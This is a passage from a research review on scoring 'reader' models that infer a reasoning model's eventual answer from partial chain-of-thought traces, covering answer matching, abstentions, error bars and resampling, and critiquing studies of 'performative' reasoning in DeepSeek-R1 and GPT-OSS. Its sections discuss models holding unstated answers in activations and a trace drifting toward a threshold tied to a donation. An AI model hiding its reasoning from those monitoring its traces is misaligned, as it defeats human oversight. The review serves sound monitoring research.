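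Zhang, Chen and colleagues' prompt gives Gemini the chunks and the correct answer but not the question. Gemini has to guess from the correct answer what kind of result to look for, so it could mistake an intermediate result at the end of a chunk for an answer. Kang and colleagues' first rule, to fix the target before reading, guards against this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe no human check of the extraction. Their probes learned to predict Gemini's labels fairly well, which suggests that the labels are not arbitrary but doesn't show how many of the extracted results were real answers to the question.

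### When are two answers the same?

Once the reader has named an answer, the experimenter has to compare it with the eventual answer. Suppose the eventual answer is 0.5, and over ten prefixes the reader outputs "0.5" four times, "1/2" three times and "one half" three times. The agreement is 40% if the experimenter requires an exact text match, and 100% if they compare numerical values.

| Method | Reports that match 0.5 | Agreement |
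|---|---|---|
| Compare the characters | "0.5" | 40% |
| Convert both to numbers, then compare | "0.5", "1/2" | 70% |
| Ask a language model whether they are equivalent | "0.5", "1/2", "one half" | 100% if the judge makes no mistakes |

The reader's reports are equally good in all three rows. The second row assumes a program that can evaluate fractions but not number words, though a more elaborate one could handle both.

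Most evidence on such errors comes from research on reinforcement learning, where a checker compares a model's answer with an answer key. The figures may not carry over exactly to readers, but the comparison is the same. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one such checker accepted practically no wrong answers on four mathematics datasets but rejected between 8 and 22 percent of the correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which the checker rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had 448/15625, which is the same number. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs that a checker may treat as different, including "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", which differ only in spacing.

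A checker's settings can greatly affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of equivalent answers. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

A language model can recognize more forms of an answer, and its instructions can define which forms are equivalent. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge to accept 1/2 for 0.5, 32/3 for 10 2/3 and (x − 1)(x + 1) for x² − 1, but to be strict about numerical values and signs. Judges also make mistakes. In the study with the 448/15625 example, a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 of 500 answers and wrongly accepted 168, while the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and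 wrongly accepted none. In a reader study, wrong acceptances inflate the measured agreement.

Matching errors can also make a trace appear to change its answer when it didn't. If a trace gives 1/2 on one line and 0.5 on a later one, a strict comparison would count two answers. Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by having the extractor convert every candidate to the form the problem asks for, and the same instruction would help a reader. Some risk remains because they checked the candidates with Math-Verify, a rule-based tool. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Math-Verify can misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

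### Answers outside mathematics

Numerical answers outside mathematics need a rule for how close counts as a match. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one summarized trace, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, where an estimate of 40 million or less would benefit the good cause. Under exact matching, every candidate before the last is a miss. With a tolerance of 15 percent, 41 million is a match. If the experimenter cares only about which side of the threshold the estimate falls on, 41 million is a miss. The experimenter has to choose the rule to fit the purpose, preferably before seeing the reports.

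Phrases are even harder to check. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model trained for the paper as a checker, using about 50,000 answers from many subjects that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The rule-based checker agreed on only 22.2 percent of them, and the language model agreed on 78.7 percent. Wrong rejections were most common when the answer was a list or a string of text.

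Matching free-form answers is difficult partly because they can differ in detail without contradicting each other. Suppose a question asks why a bridge collapsed. A prefix favors "corrosion", and the model eventually answers "corrosion of the main cable, caused by a blocked drain". A lenient judge would accept the reader's report of "corrosion" as a match, and a strict one would say that the prefix had not yet reached the answer. Kang and colleagues' rules don't settle this, because they depend on a target with a definite form and mechanical steps that lead to it, and no mechanical step turns "corrosion" into the longer answer.

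None of the extractors described here comes with a human check on free-text answers outside mathematics. Such a check would need people to label which answer each partial trace favors, including traces where the right label is "N/A", and to mark candidates the extractor misses. It would also need a rule for answers that match only in part, and a measure of how often two people applying that rule agree. Without these, a low agreement score on free-text answers could be due to errors by the reader, errors in matching, or questions with no single short answer.

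## How should agreement with the eventual answer be scored?

Suppose an experimenter gives a reader n prefixes. The reader names an answer on m of them and abstains on the rest, and c of the named answers match the eventual answer. The basic scores are

coverage = m/n

agreement among named answers = c/m

agreement over all prefixes = c/n

Agreement over all prefixes equals agreement among named answers multiplied by coverage, the fraction of prefixes for which the reader names an answer. A reader can raise its agreement among named answers by abstaining on every prefix that isn't obvious, so that score means little unless the experimenter also reports coverage.

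Selective classification, where a classifier may decline to label difficult cases, involves the same trade-off. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) also defines coverage as m/n, and measures the error rate on the accepted cases only. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) instead recommends an error rate over all cases, to capture the risk of "silent failures". For a reader, this rate is (m − c)/n, the share of all prefixes on which it outputs an answer other than the eventual one. This rate is suitable when a wrong report does more harm than no report.

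### How much is an abstention worth?

In a hypothetical experiment, a reader model is given the first 20 percent of each trace for ten four-option questions. It names an answer for four of the questions, and three of those match the eventual answer. Forced answering at the same points matches the eventual answer on six of the ten.

| Treatment of the six abstentions | Calculation | Reader's agreement | Forced answering's lead |
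|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 3/10 | 30% | 30 points |
| Credit them at chance | (3 + 6 × 0.25)/10 | 45% | 15 points |
| Leave them out | 3/4 | 75% | −15 points |

The reader's reports are the same in all three rows. A researcher who used the top row might conclude that the model had settled on many answers that its text didn't yet show. The bottom row suggests that the text shows more than the model's own forced answers do.

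The comparison in the bottom row is unfair because the reader's score covers four prefixes and the forced-answering score covers ten, and the reader presumably named answers where the text was clearest. If forced answering was right on all four of those prefixes, it scores 100 percent on them, compared with the reader's 75 percent. An experimenter who leaves out abstentions should therefore score both methods on only the prefixes where the reader named an answer.

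Counting abstentions as wrong is reasonable if the goal is to measure how often someone could learn the eventual answer from the reader. Chance credit is fairer for comparing the reader with a method that must always choose, since it gives the reader's expected score if each "N/A" were replaced with a random letter. It is probably still a little harsh, because a reader that had to choose could often do better than random, for instance when the text has already ruled out two options. With open-ended answers, a random guess is almost never right, so the top two rows are nearly the same.

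Boppana and colleagues let their reader answer "N/A", but they don't specify in their methods section how they scored it. They report that the reader's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond starts near chance. If abstentions counted as wrong and the reader abstained on most early prefixes, its accuracy would start near zero. So they gave abstentions some credit, they left them out, or the reader named answers early on despite instructions to be cautious.

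The choice also affects their "performativity rate", which compares how fast the accuracy curves rise. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, take the slopes in bins of 5 percent of the trace, and average the differences. In simplified form, the rate is

|Δ probe − Δ reader|,

where Δ is the gain in accuracy, and forced answering can take the place of the probe. Suppose both methods in the invented experiment reach 100 percent by the end. Forced answering gains 40 points from the 20 percent mark onward, and the reader gains 70, 55 or 25 points, depending on the treatment of abstentions. The simplified rate is then 30, 15 or 15 points. Because of the absolute value, the last two look the same, although the reader starts behind forced answering in one case and ahead of it in the other.

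### Why not score against the correct answer?

Scoring against the answer key would penalize a reader for correctly following a trace to a wrong answer. It can also count agreement where there is none. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at each step whether a model's activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. They counted a match if both were true or neither was. If a model heads for a wrong answer from the start and the correct answer never meets either condition, the trace gets a perfect score, even if the activations settled on the wrong answer long before the text did. They separated results by correctness, which helps limit this problem.

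In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) used only the 1,880 of their 2,520 traces that ended correctly. The correct answer and the eventual answer are the same on those traces, so a model that solves the problem itself can't be distinguished from one that reads the answer from the trace. In one example, a seating problem, the first of 141 steps only set up the calculation, but that was enough to produce the correct answer.

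Traces that end in a wrong answer are the best test of whether the second model is reading the trace or just solving the question itself. If 90 of 100 traces end correctly, a model that ignores the traces and solves every question would match the eventual answer on those 90 and on none of the other ten. A model that does read the traces might match 81 of the correct endings and nine of the wrong ones. Both would score 90 percent overall, so the experimenter should report agreement separately for correct and wrong endings.

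Lower agreement on wrong endings doesn't prove that the reader solved the questions, because wrong endings are harder to predict even for a perfect reader. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut traces partway and had the model continue again from the cut, and the new run reproduced the original answer more often when that answer was correct. A reader that repeatedly names the correct answer where the text offers no support for it is probably solving the question. Agreement on wrong endings doesn't prove that the reader relied on the trace either, because a reader that shares the reasoning model's misconceptions can arrive at the same wrong answer by itself.

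### Averaging over traces of different lengths

Traces vary from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so researchers usually average results at relative positions, which lets every trace contribute to every point on the curve. For example, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut each trace at intervals of 10 percent of its tokens. But relative position is known only after a trace has ended, so a result at "20 percent" doesn't translate directly into a rule for live use.

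Averaging by the number of tokens written avoids this, but short traces then drop out of the average as they finish. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured the size of this effect for forced answers on mathematics problems in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model fell by 8.3 points among the traces still running. Accuracy on the traces that kept running rose by 8.5 points, but easier traces, which tended to be correct, finished early, and their loss lowered the average by 16.8 points. A reader's agreement curve could fall for the same reason without any reading getting worse. Scoring the same traces at every cut avoids this problem.

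A single average over all positions can also mislead. If a trace states its answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it, the reader can match the later half of the prefixes with little more than repeating that answer. Long traces also have more paragraphs, and so more prefixes, which gives them more weight when prefixes are pooled. Suppose a reader matches 45 of 90 prefixes from one trace and all ten from another. Pooling the prefixes gives 55 percent, while averaging the two traces' scores gives 75 percent. For their probes, Boppana and colleagues averaged within each question first, so that every question counted equally.

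### When does agreement become stable?

Another way to summarize a trace is by the point from which the reader is right and stays right. If there are K prefixes, rₖ is the reader's report on prefix k and y is the eventual answer, then

k_stable = min{k : rⱼ = y for all j ≥ k},

and k_stable/K is the relative position of first stable agreement.

Requiring stable agreement helps keep lucky guesses from counting. Suppose a reader reports B, N/A, A, A, B, B on the six steps of the invented planet trace, which ends on B. The first match is at step 1, where the text had only listed the options, but stable agreement begins at step 5. A reader that picks letters at random on a four-option question has a 68 percent chance of at least one match in its first four reports. Zhai and colleagues used a first-match rule, taking the shortest prefix from which a model gave the correct answer, regardless of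 its answers at later cuts. Lucky guesses are rare on their mathematics problems, but the rule would work badly for multiple choice.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines a stable point for probabilities as the first cut after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end. It leaves traces with no such point out of the average. For a reader, this omission would make agreement look earlier than it is, because it drops the traces on which the reader never settled. The experimenter should at least report how many traces were left out.

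A description of the score should also state how it treats "N/A" and how far apart the cuts are. Under the formula above, a single "N/A" after a match breaks the stability, whereas a looser rule would let only a different answer break it. Closer cuts catch more brief disagreements. When Zhou and colleagues checked 240 traces every 512 tokens, they found five that had a correct forced answer early on but ended wrong, and they found seven when they checked every 256.

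### How large should the error bars be?

Prefixes of one trace share a question, an eventual answer and much of their text. If the reader model misreads the trace early on, it may be wrong at ten cuts in a row, and those errors are closer to one mistake than to ten independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated questions. With k prefixes per trace and a correlation of ρ between their scores, it is

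1 + ρ(k − 1).

Suppose an experimenter cuts 100 traces, each from a different question, at 20 points and finds 70 percent agreement. Treating all 2,000 prefixes as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point. If ρ, the correlation in agreement between prefixes of the same trace, is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 2,000 prefixes then give about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.3 points.

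The simplest correction is to average the scores within each question, then compute the standard error from the 100 averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also gives a formula for clustered data. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the formula gave a standard error three times the naive one. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random, should redraw whole questions with all their prefixes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, redraws whole clusters. If a question has several traces, they should stay together too. Zhai and colleagues redrew problems rather than traces because they had three traces for each problem.

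Results can be spread unevenly across questions. Zhou and colleagues ran a model eight times on each of 367 problems and counted the traces that had a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40 percent of these traces.

When comparing a reader with forced answering, it is better to score the difference on each question and compute the standard error of the mean difference. Questions that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. Under Miller's formula, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the mean difference if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

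*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas also fail on small samples. For the reader that was right on three of four named answers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 33 to 117 percent. An exact binomial interval runs from about 19 to 99 percent, so 75 percent is a very imprecise estimate of the reader's accuracy.

### Agreement by chance, and answers that never change

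Chance correction rescales agreement so that random guessing scores zero and perfect agreement scores one:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With four equally common options, pₑ is 0.25, and an agreement of 75 percent becomes 0.67.

The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is higher when the reader and the model favor the same letters. To calculate it, multiply the reader's rate of naming each option by the model's rate of ending on it, then add the products. If both choose A 70 percent of the time and each of the other three letters 10 percent of the time, pₑ is 0.52, and 75 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. Ballon and colleagues found such a preference in one Qwen3 model, which often used a formatting command in its traces that tilted its answers toward A.

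This correction doesn't deal with a more serious problem, which is that most answers never change. Suppose a model's forced answer before any reasoning matches its eventual answer on 80 of 100 questions. Repeating the initial answer at every cut then scores 80 percent without any reading. One reader might score 82 percent by matching 79 of those 80 traces and three of the 20 that change. Another might match 66 and 16, for the same total. Only the second is good at following changes. The experimenter should therefore compare readers with this no-change rule, and report the 20 changing traces separately. (How often a model can predict the eventual answer from the question alone is a related baseline.)

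Ballon and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model was right before and after reasoning, with groups such as "gained" and "lost". Their "stable wrong" group includes questions where the model switched from one wrong answer to another. For scoring a reader, those switches should count as a change in answer.

In traces whose favored answer changes, it also helps to score prefixes from before and after the change separately. Before the change, an accurate report of the favored answer will often differ from the eventual one. High agreement there suggests that the reader model is using something other than the text, such as its own knowledge of the subject.

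### Scoring a reader that gives probabilities

If the reader gives a probability pₐ for each option a, the experimenter can use the Brier score:

B = Σₐ (pₐ − oₐ)²,

where oₐ is 1 for the eventual answer and 0 for every other option. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The table scores four possible reports on a prefix of the planet trace, which ends on Venus. All of them give Mars and Jupiter equal probabilities.

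| Mercury | Venus | Mars and Jupiter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 each | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.62 |

A reader model that can't tell which answer the trace favors gives each answer equal probability instead of responding "N/A", so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how to score an abstention. A confident wrong prediction scores far worse than equal probabilities, and the reader gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities.

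Calibration is a separate check. If a reader gives its favored answer a probability of 90 percent on 20 prefixes, about 18 of those answers should match the eventual answer. If only 14 do, the reader is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a reader that always gives 25 percent to each of four equally common options is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answer the trace favors. Checking early and late prefixes separately also helps, because overconfidence on early ones can cancel out underconfidence on late ones when they are pooled.

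Calibration also depends on the target. Ballon and colleagues found that models' confidence rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers. This is poor calibration if the target is the correct answer, but a reader that forecasts the eventual answer should have high confidence near the end of a trace even when that answer is wrong.

A result by Zhou and colleagues suggests a further test. They point out that an exact forecast of a fixed outcome can't predict its own next revision:

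E[Φₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Φₜ,

where Φₜ is the forecast at step t and Fₜ is everything written so far. They apply this to the chance that a trace ends correctly, but it holds equally for the chance that it ends on Venus. Suppose a reader gives its favored answer 60 percent at one cut, and that same answer gets 75 percent on average at the next. The reader was too cautious at the first cut, because it could have predicted the rise. This test applies only to forecasts, since a report of what the text favors now can drift in a predictable direction and still be accurate.

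### Resampling from the same prefix

A reader might give Mercury and Venus 50 percent each for two reasons. The trace may use private shorthand that the reader can't follow, even though the reasoning model is certain to answer Venus. Or the trace may be clear, and the reasoning model could still give either answer. We can't tell which is the case from a single eventual answer.

Running the model again from the same prefix can. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues generated N = 16 independent continuations from each prefix and used the share that ended on each answer as its estimated probability:

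p̂ₖ(a) = (number of continuations from prefix k that end on a)/N.

If all 16 end on Venus and the reader gives Venus and Mercury 50 percent each, either the reader missed something in the text or the text leaves out information that determines the model's answer. If ten end on Venus and six on Mercury, the 50–50 reading is mostly justified. The experimenter can measure the distance between the reader's probabilities and the split of final answers as half the sum of the absolute differences. A reader that gives Venus 90 percent and Mercury 10 percent is 27.5 percentage points away from the ten-to-six split.

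Continuations also give an estimate of the highest possible agreement. With a ten-to-six split, always naming Venus would match about 62.5 percent of runs, and no report based on the prefix could be expected to do better. If the stored trace ended on Mercury, the reader's report of Venus counts as a miss even though it was the best forecast available. Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chances were equal, the more common answer would still take about 60 percent of them on average, so this method tends to overestimate the highest possible agreement.

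The main drawback of resampling is the compute it requires. Cutting a trace of K tokens every s tokens and sampling N continuations per cut takes about N(⌈K/s⌉ + 1) continuations. For a 600-token trace cut every 16 tokens, with 16 continuations per cut, that is 624. Longer traces need more cuts and longer continuations, so at a fixed spacing the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the trace length. Even with ten evenly spaced cuts, starting from the empty prefix, 16 continuations per cut would take about 88 times as many tokens as the original trace, or nearly 1.3 million for a trace of 14,400 tokens. Boppana and colleagues say thorough resampling may take too much compute for models as large as theirs.

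Some designs need less compute. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) generated one completion from each partial trace. One completion can't give the probabilities at a particular prefix, but averaging over many prefixes shows how often a second run reaches the same answer. Zhou and colleagues generated four continuations from each of 379 chosen prefixes whose forced answer was correct. For 348 of these prefixes, all four continuations kept that answer.

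Continuations can serve as the reference when the reader forecasts the final answer, but they can mislead when it reports which answer the partial trace favors. At 90 of those prefixes, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and adopt a specific wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterward, the model gave that wrong answer 64.4 percent of the time, but only 5.0 percent of continuations ended on it. They didn't test a reader, but one reporting the favored answer would probably have named the inserted one. That report would have described the text accurately, yet scoring it against the continuations would have counted it as wrong almost every time. Reports of the favored answer need human labels as their reference.

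## How often, and how early, do readers match the eventual answer?

Boppana and colleagues made the most direct measurement so far. On the easier of their two question sets, the reader starts well behind forced answering and probes, then catches up. On the harder set, all three methods improve at about the same pace, at least for DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that a model often holds its answer to an easy question well before its text reveals it. But they told the reader to be cautious, which could by itself produce a lag.

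### The accuracy curves

The experiment used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the only reader. The researchers dropped the MMLU-Redux questions that its annotators had marked as faulty, which left 5,280 of 5,700. They tested all three methods on 528 questions held out of the probes' training data. On GPQA-Diamond they tested 157 questions, using the probes trained on MMLU-Redux.

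Boppana and colleagues plot each method's accuracy at predicting the eventual answer against the relative position in the trace. They don't tabulate the reader's accuracy, so the result is mainly the shapes of the curves.

On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes match the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start, for both models. The reader is much less accurate at first but improves steeply, while the other two methods have little room to improve.

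On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods rises gradually. The paper describes their starting accuracy as around chance, with probes and forced answers somewhat ahead of the reader. A separate plot suggests that R1's early answers were a little better than guesses. At the start of R1's traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40 percent of the questions, whereas two methods guessing independently among four options would both be wrong about 56 percent of the time.

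Averaged over all positions, R1's best probe was right 68 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 88 percent on MMLU-Redux. The GPT-OSS probe was right only 51 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond. Further training on about 20 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference to either model's probe. These figures may slightly overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers report whichever layer did best on the test questions.

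### The slope difference

Boppana and colleagues summarize a pair of these curves in one number, the performativity rate, which compares how quickly the two methods improve. They fit a smooth quadratic curve to each method's accuracy, a(t) = α + βt + γt², where t runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, so the slope at t is β + 2γt. They subtract one method's slope from the other's in each 5 percent of the trace, average the 20 differences and ignore the sign of the result. The smoothing matters most for GPT-OSS, whose traces have fewer steps.

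The midpoints of the bins average 0.5, so the average slope of a curve is β + γ, which equals a(1) − a(0), the total gain in accuracy along the fitted curve. The measure is therefore the absolute difference between two total gains, assuming, as above, that the absolute value is taken after averaging.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
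| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The first value means that the reader gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe over the course of R1's MMLU-Redux traces. If the two methods finish close together, those 42 points are roughly the probe's head start. The head start also depends on the method. On MMLU-Redux, when the probe and the forced answer disagreed early in the trace, the forced answer was right more often for R1, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. This fits the table, where forced answering has the larger value for R1 and the probe does for GPT-OSS.

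A probe can stay ahead of a reader throughout a trace even when the slope difference is near zero. If the probe is exactly 30 points ahead from start to finish, the slope difference is 0, although the probe gets more from the activations than the reader gets from the text at every position. If the probe starts 45 points ahead and the reader closes the gap at a steady rate by the end, the slope difference is 0.45, but the average lead is only 22.5 points. R1's slope difference of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore shows that the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, but it doesn't rule out a lead for the probe throughout.

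The GPQA-Diamond values also rest on only 157 questions. At an accuracy near 50 percent, each point on a curve has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The paper's table has no confidence intervals, and a true slope difference of several points could easily produce a value as small as 0.012.

On GPQA-Diamond, the harder set, R1's result is near zero, but GPT-OSS's probe value is 0.227, about half its value on MMLU-Redux. The probe may account for part of this, since it transferred poorly to GPQA-Diamond and was overconfident there. But forced answering, which needs no transfer between question sets, still gives 0.185. The measure ignores the sign, so these numbers alone don't show which method gained more. The claim that the text keeps pace with the model on hard questions therefore has good support from R1 and much weaker support from GPT-OSS.

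### Smaller versions of R1

DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" models, which it trained on R1's outputs. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four of them, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They left out GPQA-Diamond because it was so hard for these models that their answers were concentrated on a few options.

The best probes averaged 55, 64, 72 and 73 percent, in order of model size. For the two smallest models, the probe was more accurate than both the reader and forced answering throughout the trace. For the 14B and 32B models, forced answering was about as accurate as the probe at first, but its accuracy fell in the second half of the trace while the probe stayed accurate.

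Besides the disruption of an abrupt stop, the researchers suggest that the 14B model's forced answer may depend too much on whatever the trace is working out at that moment. For example, a model interrupted while checking option C may answer C, even if it would have gone on to choose B. Under either explanation, a late forced answer is a poor guide to what these models will conclude, so a reader can do better than forced answering late in such a trace without being especially good at interpreting it.

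The gap between probe and reader was smaller for the distilled models than for R1, particularly in the first half of the trace. The researchers attribute this to the same questions being harder for a small model, which therefore has to work out more of its answers in the trace. That is plausible, but the small models' probes were also less accurate, and a weaker probe narrows the gap even if the text reveals no more about the answer. For the 14B model, the probes at most layers failed to predict the answer at all, and the researchers suspect unstable training. R1's gap, though larger at first, closed faster than those of the smaller models.

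### Does the model hold an answer it hasn't voiced?

Boppana and colleagues take the MMLU-Redux result to mean that much of R1's and GPT-OSS's reasoning on easy questions is performative. On the project's web page, they add that they don't mean to accuse the models of deception. Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative, with speakers trying to be relevant, truthful, clear and brief. Training that rewards correct answers tends to keep a trace relevant and mostly true, but it doesn't reward stating a conclusion early or stopping once the answer is clear. A reader that expects a cooperative speaker may therefore wait for the trace to state its answer, which happens late.

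Some of the evidence for early answers comes from the probe rather than the reader's predictions. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from R1 (41 percent), the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90 percent from start to finish. For GPT-OSS, this happened in 124 of 514 traces (24 percent).

The probe can also be used to cut traces short. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence and took the probe's answer, they saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond they saved 33 percent with no loss of accuracy. So even on this harder set, where the slope difference is almost zero, about a third of the text came after the probe could predict the answer from the activations.

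Experiments on other models also found that answers can be present early. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple probes on the last token before instruction-tuned chat models began their reasoning. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found flipped more than half of the answers. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone because it shows that the early activations help determine the answer. A probe might predict an answer just because the question is easy and the model is sure to get it right later.

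*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues among the studies establishing that an early answer is readable from activations. It recommends checking the activations for an early answer instead of auditing the trace afterward. That advice is based on the probes, so it doesn't depend on how well Gemini read the text.

However, an answer extracted early from a model may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) had models answer arithmetic problems immediately at successive points in a trace. Some were often right when they had seen only the problem, then became less accurate partway through the reasoning. The paper counts a model as committed only from the point after which every immediate answer is correct. This point usually came near the end of the trace, much later than the first correct answer. The fall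 in accuracy resembles that of the 14B and 32B distilled models, though theirs began only in the second half.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes a similar standard, by which a model has committed once its eventual answer leads the alternatives by a sufficient margin and keeps that lead until the answer appears in the text. The 215 R1 traces with constantly high probe confidence nearly meet this standard, and they justify the claim that R1 held an unstated answer in about two fifths of its MMLU-Redux traces. For the other traces, high average accuracy early in the reasoning shows that an answer was available, but some of those answers may have been provisional.

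### Could the instruction to be cautious cause the lag?

A reader that must return "N/A" until the signal is clear will lag somewhat. How much this affects the curves depends on how the paper scores abstentions, which it doesn't specify.

The effect would be largest if the researchers counted every "N/A" as wrong. Giving abstentions chance credit would then raise the reader's accuracy at any position by at most 25 points, and by that much only if the reader had abstained on every question there. Subtracting 25 points from the four MMLU-Redux values in the table leaves a gap of 8 to 26 points. The calculation is rough because the values come from smoothed curves, but it suggests that counting abstentions as wrong wouldn't account for the whole gap. The reader's near-chance start on GPQA-Diamond also makes it less likely that the researchers scored abstentions this way.

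If the researchers gave abstentions chance credit from the start, the table already includes that correction, but abstaining could still have lowered the reader's score wherever the text supported a better-than-random guess. If they left abstentions out, abstaining can't have lowered the score directly, and the lag would mean that Gemini often named the wrong option early on. But the reader's curve would then cover fewer questions than the other two at each position. The researchers have put all three methods' predictions for each trace in a public data viewer, so it should be possible to compare these ways of scoring abstentions without running any model again.

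Even with perfect scoring, forced answering has an advantage over the reader at the beginning of the trace. The reader is not allowed to solve the question, so it has almost nothing to go on, while forced answering can use the question and all of the reasoning model's knowledge about it. If R1 can answer 80 percent of a set of questions without any reasoning, forced answering will start at about 80 percent, while a reader that obeys the rules and misses nothing in the trace will start near chance. This gap reflects R1's existing knowledge, and would be just as large if R1 stated its answer in the second sentence of every trace.

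The gap shows that the text conceals an answer only if it persists after the model has had room to state that answer. The token savings suggest that this often happens on MMLU-Redux, but they don't show how much of the saved text came before the reader caught up. A more direct measure would count, for each trace, the tokens between the point where the probe becomes stable and the point where the reader does. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* defines such a "lead" in tokens, but ends it where a program can first determine the answer from the text. That point usually comes after a reader could tell which answer the text favors, so the lead would tend to be longer.

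The contrast between the two question sets is better supported, because forced answers and probes, which don't depend on the reader's instructions, did much better at the start on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond. The instructions could still affect the sets unequally. A model answering a recall question may begin by going through the options, which the reader has to treat as neutral. This takes up a larger share of a short trace, so the reader would appear to lag for longer relative to the trace's length. That could increase the contrast, but it can't explain why the other two methods start so much higher on MMLU-Redux.

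There is good evidence that many MMLU-Redux answers are available early and, for R1, that easy and hard questions differ. The size of the reader's lag is much less certain, because it combines the effects of the model's prior knowledge, the wording of the prompt and whatever the text doesn't reveal.

### Would another reader catch up sooner?

Because the experiment used only one reader and one prompt, it can't show whether information was missing from the text or Gemini overlooked it. Most other studies that pass partial traces to a second model, such as *Reasoning that Travels*, use that model as a receiver, so their results don't measure how well it can tell which answer a trace favors. Sullivan and Koller did test readers, but their task was too different from Gemini's to compare the scores.

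The closest comparison with a stronger reader comes from Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who published nine tests of how well different methods analyze reasoning traces. They compared versions of GPT-5.2 with different prompts, which served as the readers, with probes and a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. The best of these other methods beat the best reader on six of the nine tests.

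One test was to predict whether a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers ran the model 50 times from each prefix and kept only prefixes where at least 45 runs agreed. Every prefix ended just before the trace stated an answer, so even in the middle of a long trace, the reasoning looked as if it might be about to end. Probes scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even when trained on other kinds of problem. Readers that gave a confidence rating scored 0.60 to 0.62 on familiar material.

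The readers predicted too often that a trace was about to stop, an error in the opposite direction from Gemini's supposed caution. Half of the prefixes were close to the end, but the readers predicted an imminent stop for 67 to 100 percent of all prefixes, depending on the prompt and examples. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts, and none removed this bias. A reader can therefore make one kind of prediction about a trace far too often and another kind too rarely.

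Using only the text, the word-frequency classifier also did much better than the readers on this test, so the text must have contained a signal that GPT-5.2 missed. Predicting when a trace will end is a different task from naming the answer it favors, and the classifier had thousands of training examples. But the result shows why a gap between a probe and one reader can't be taken as the difference in information between a model's activations and its text.

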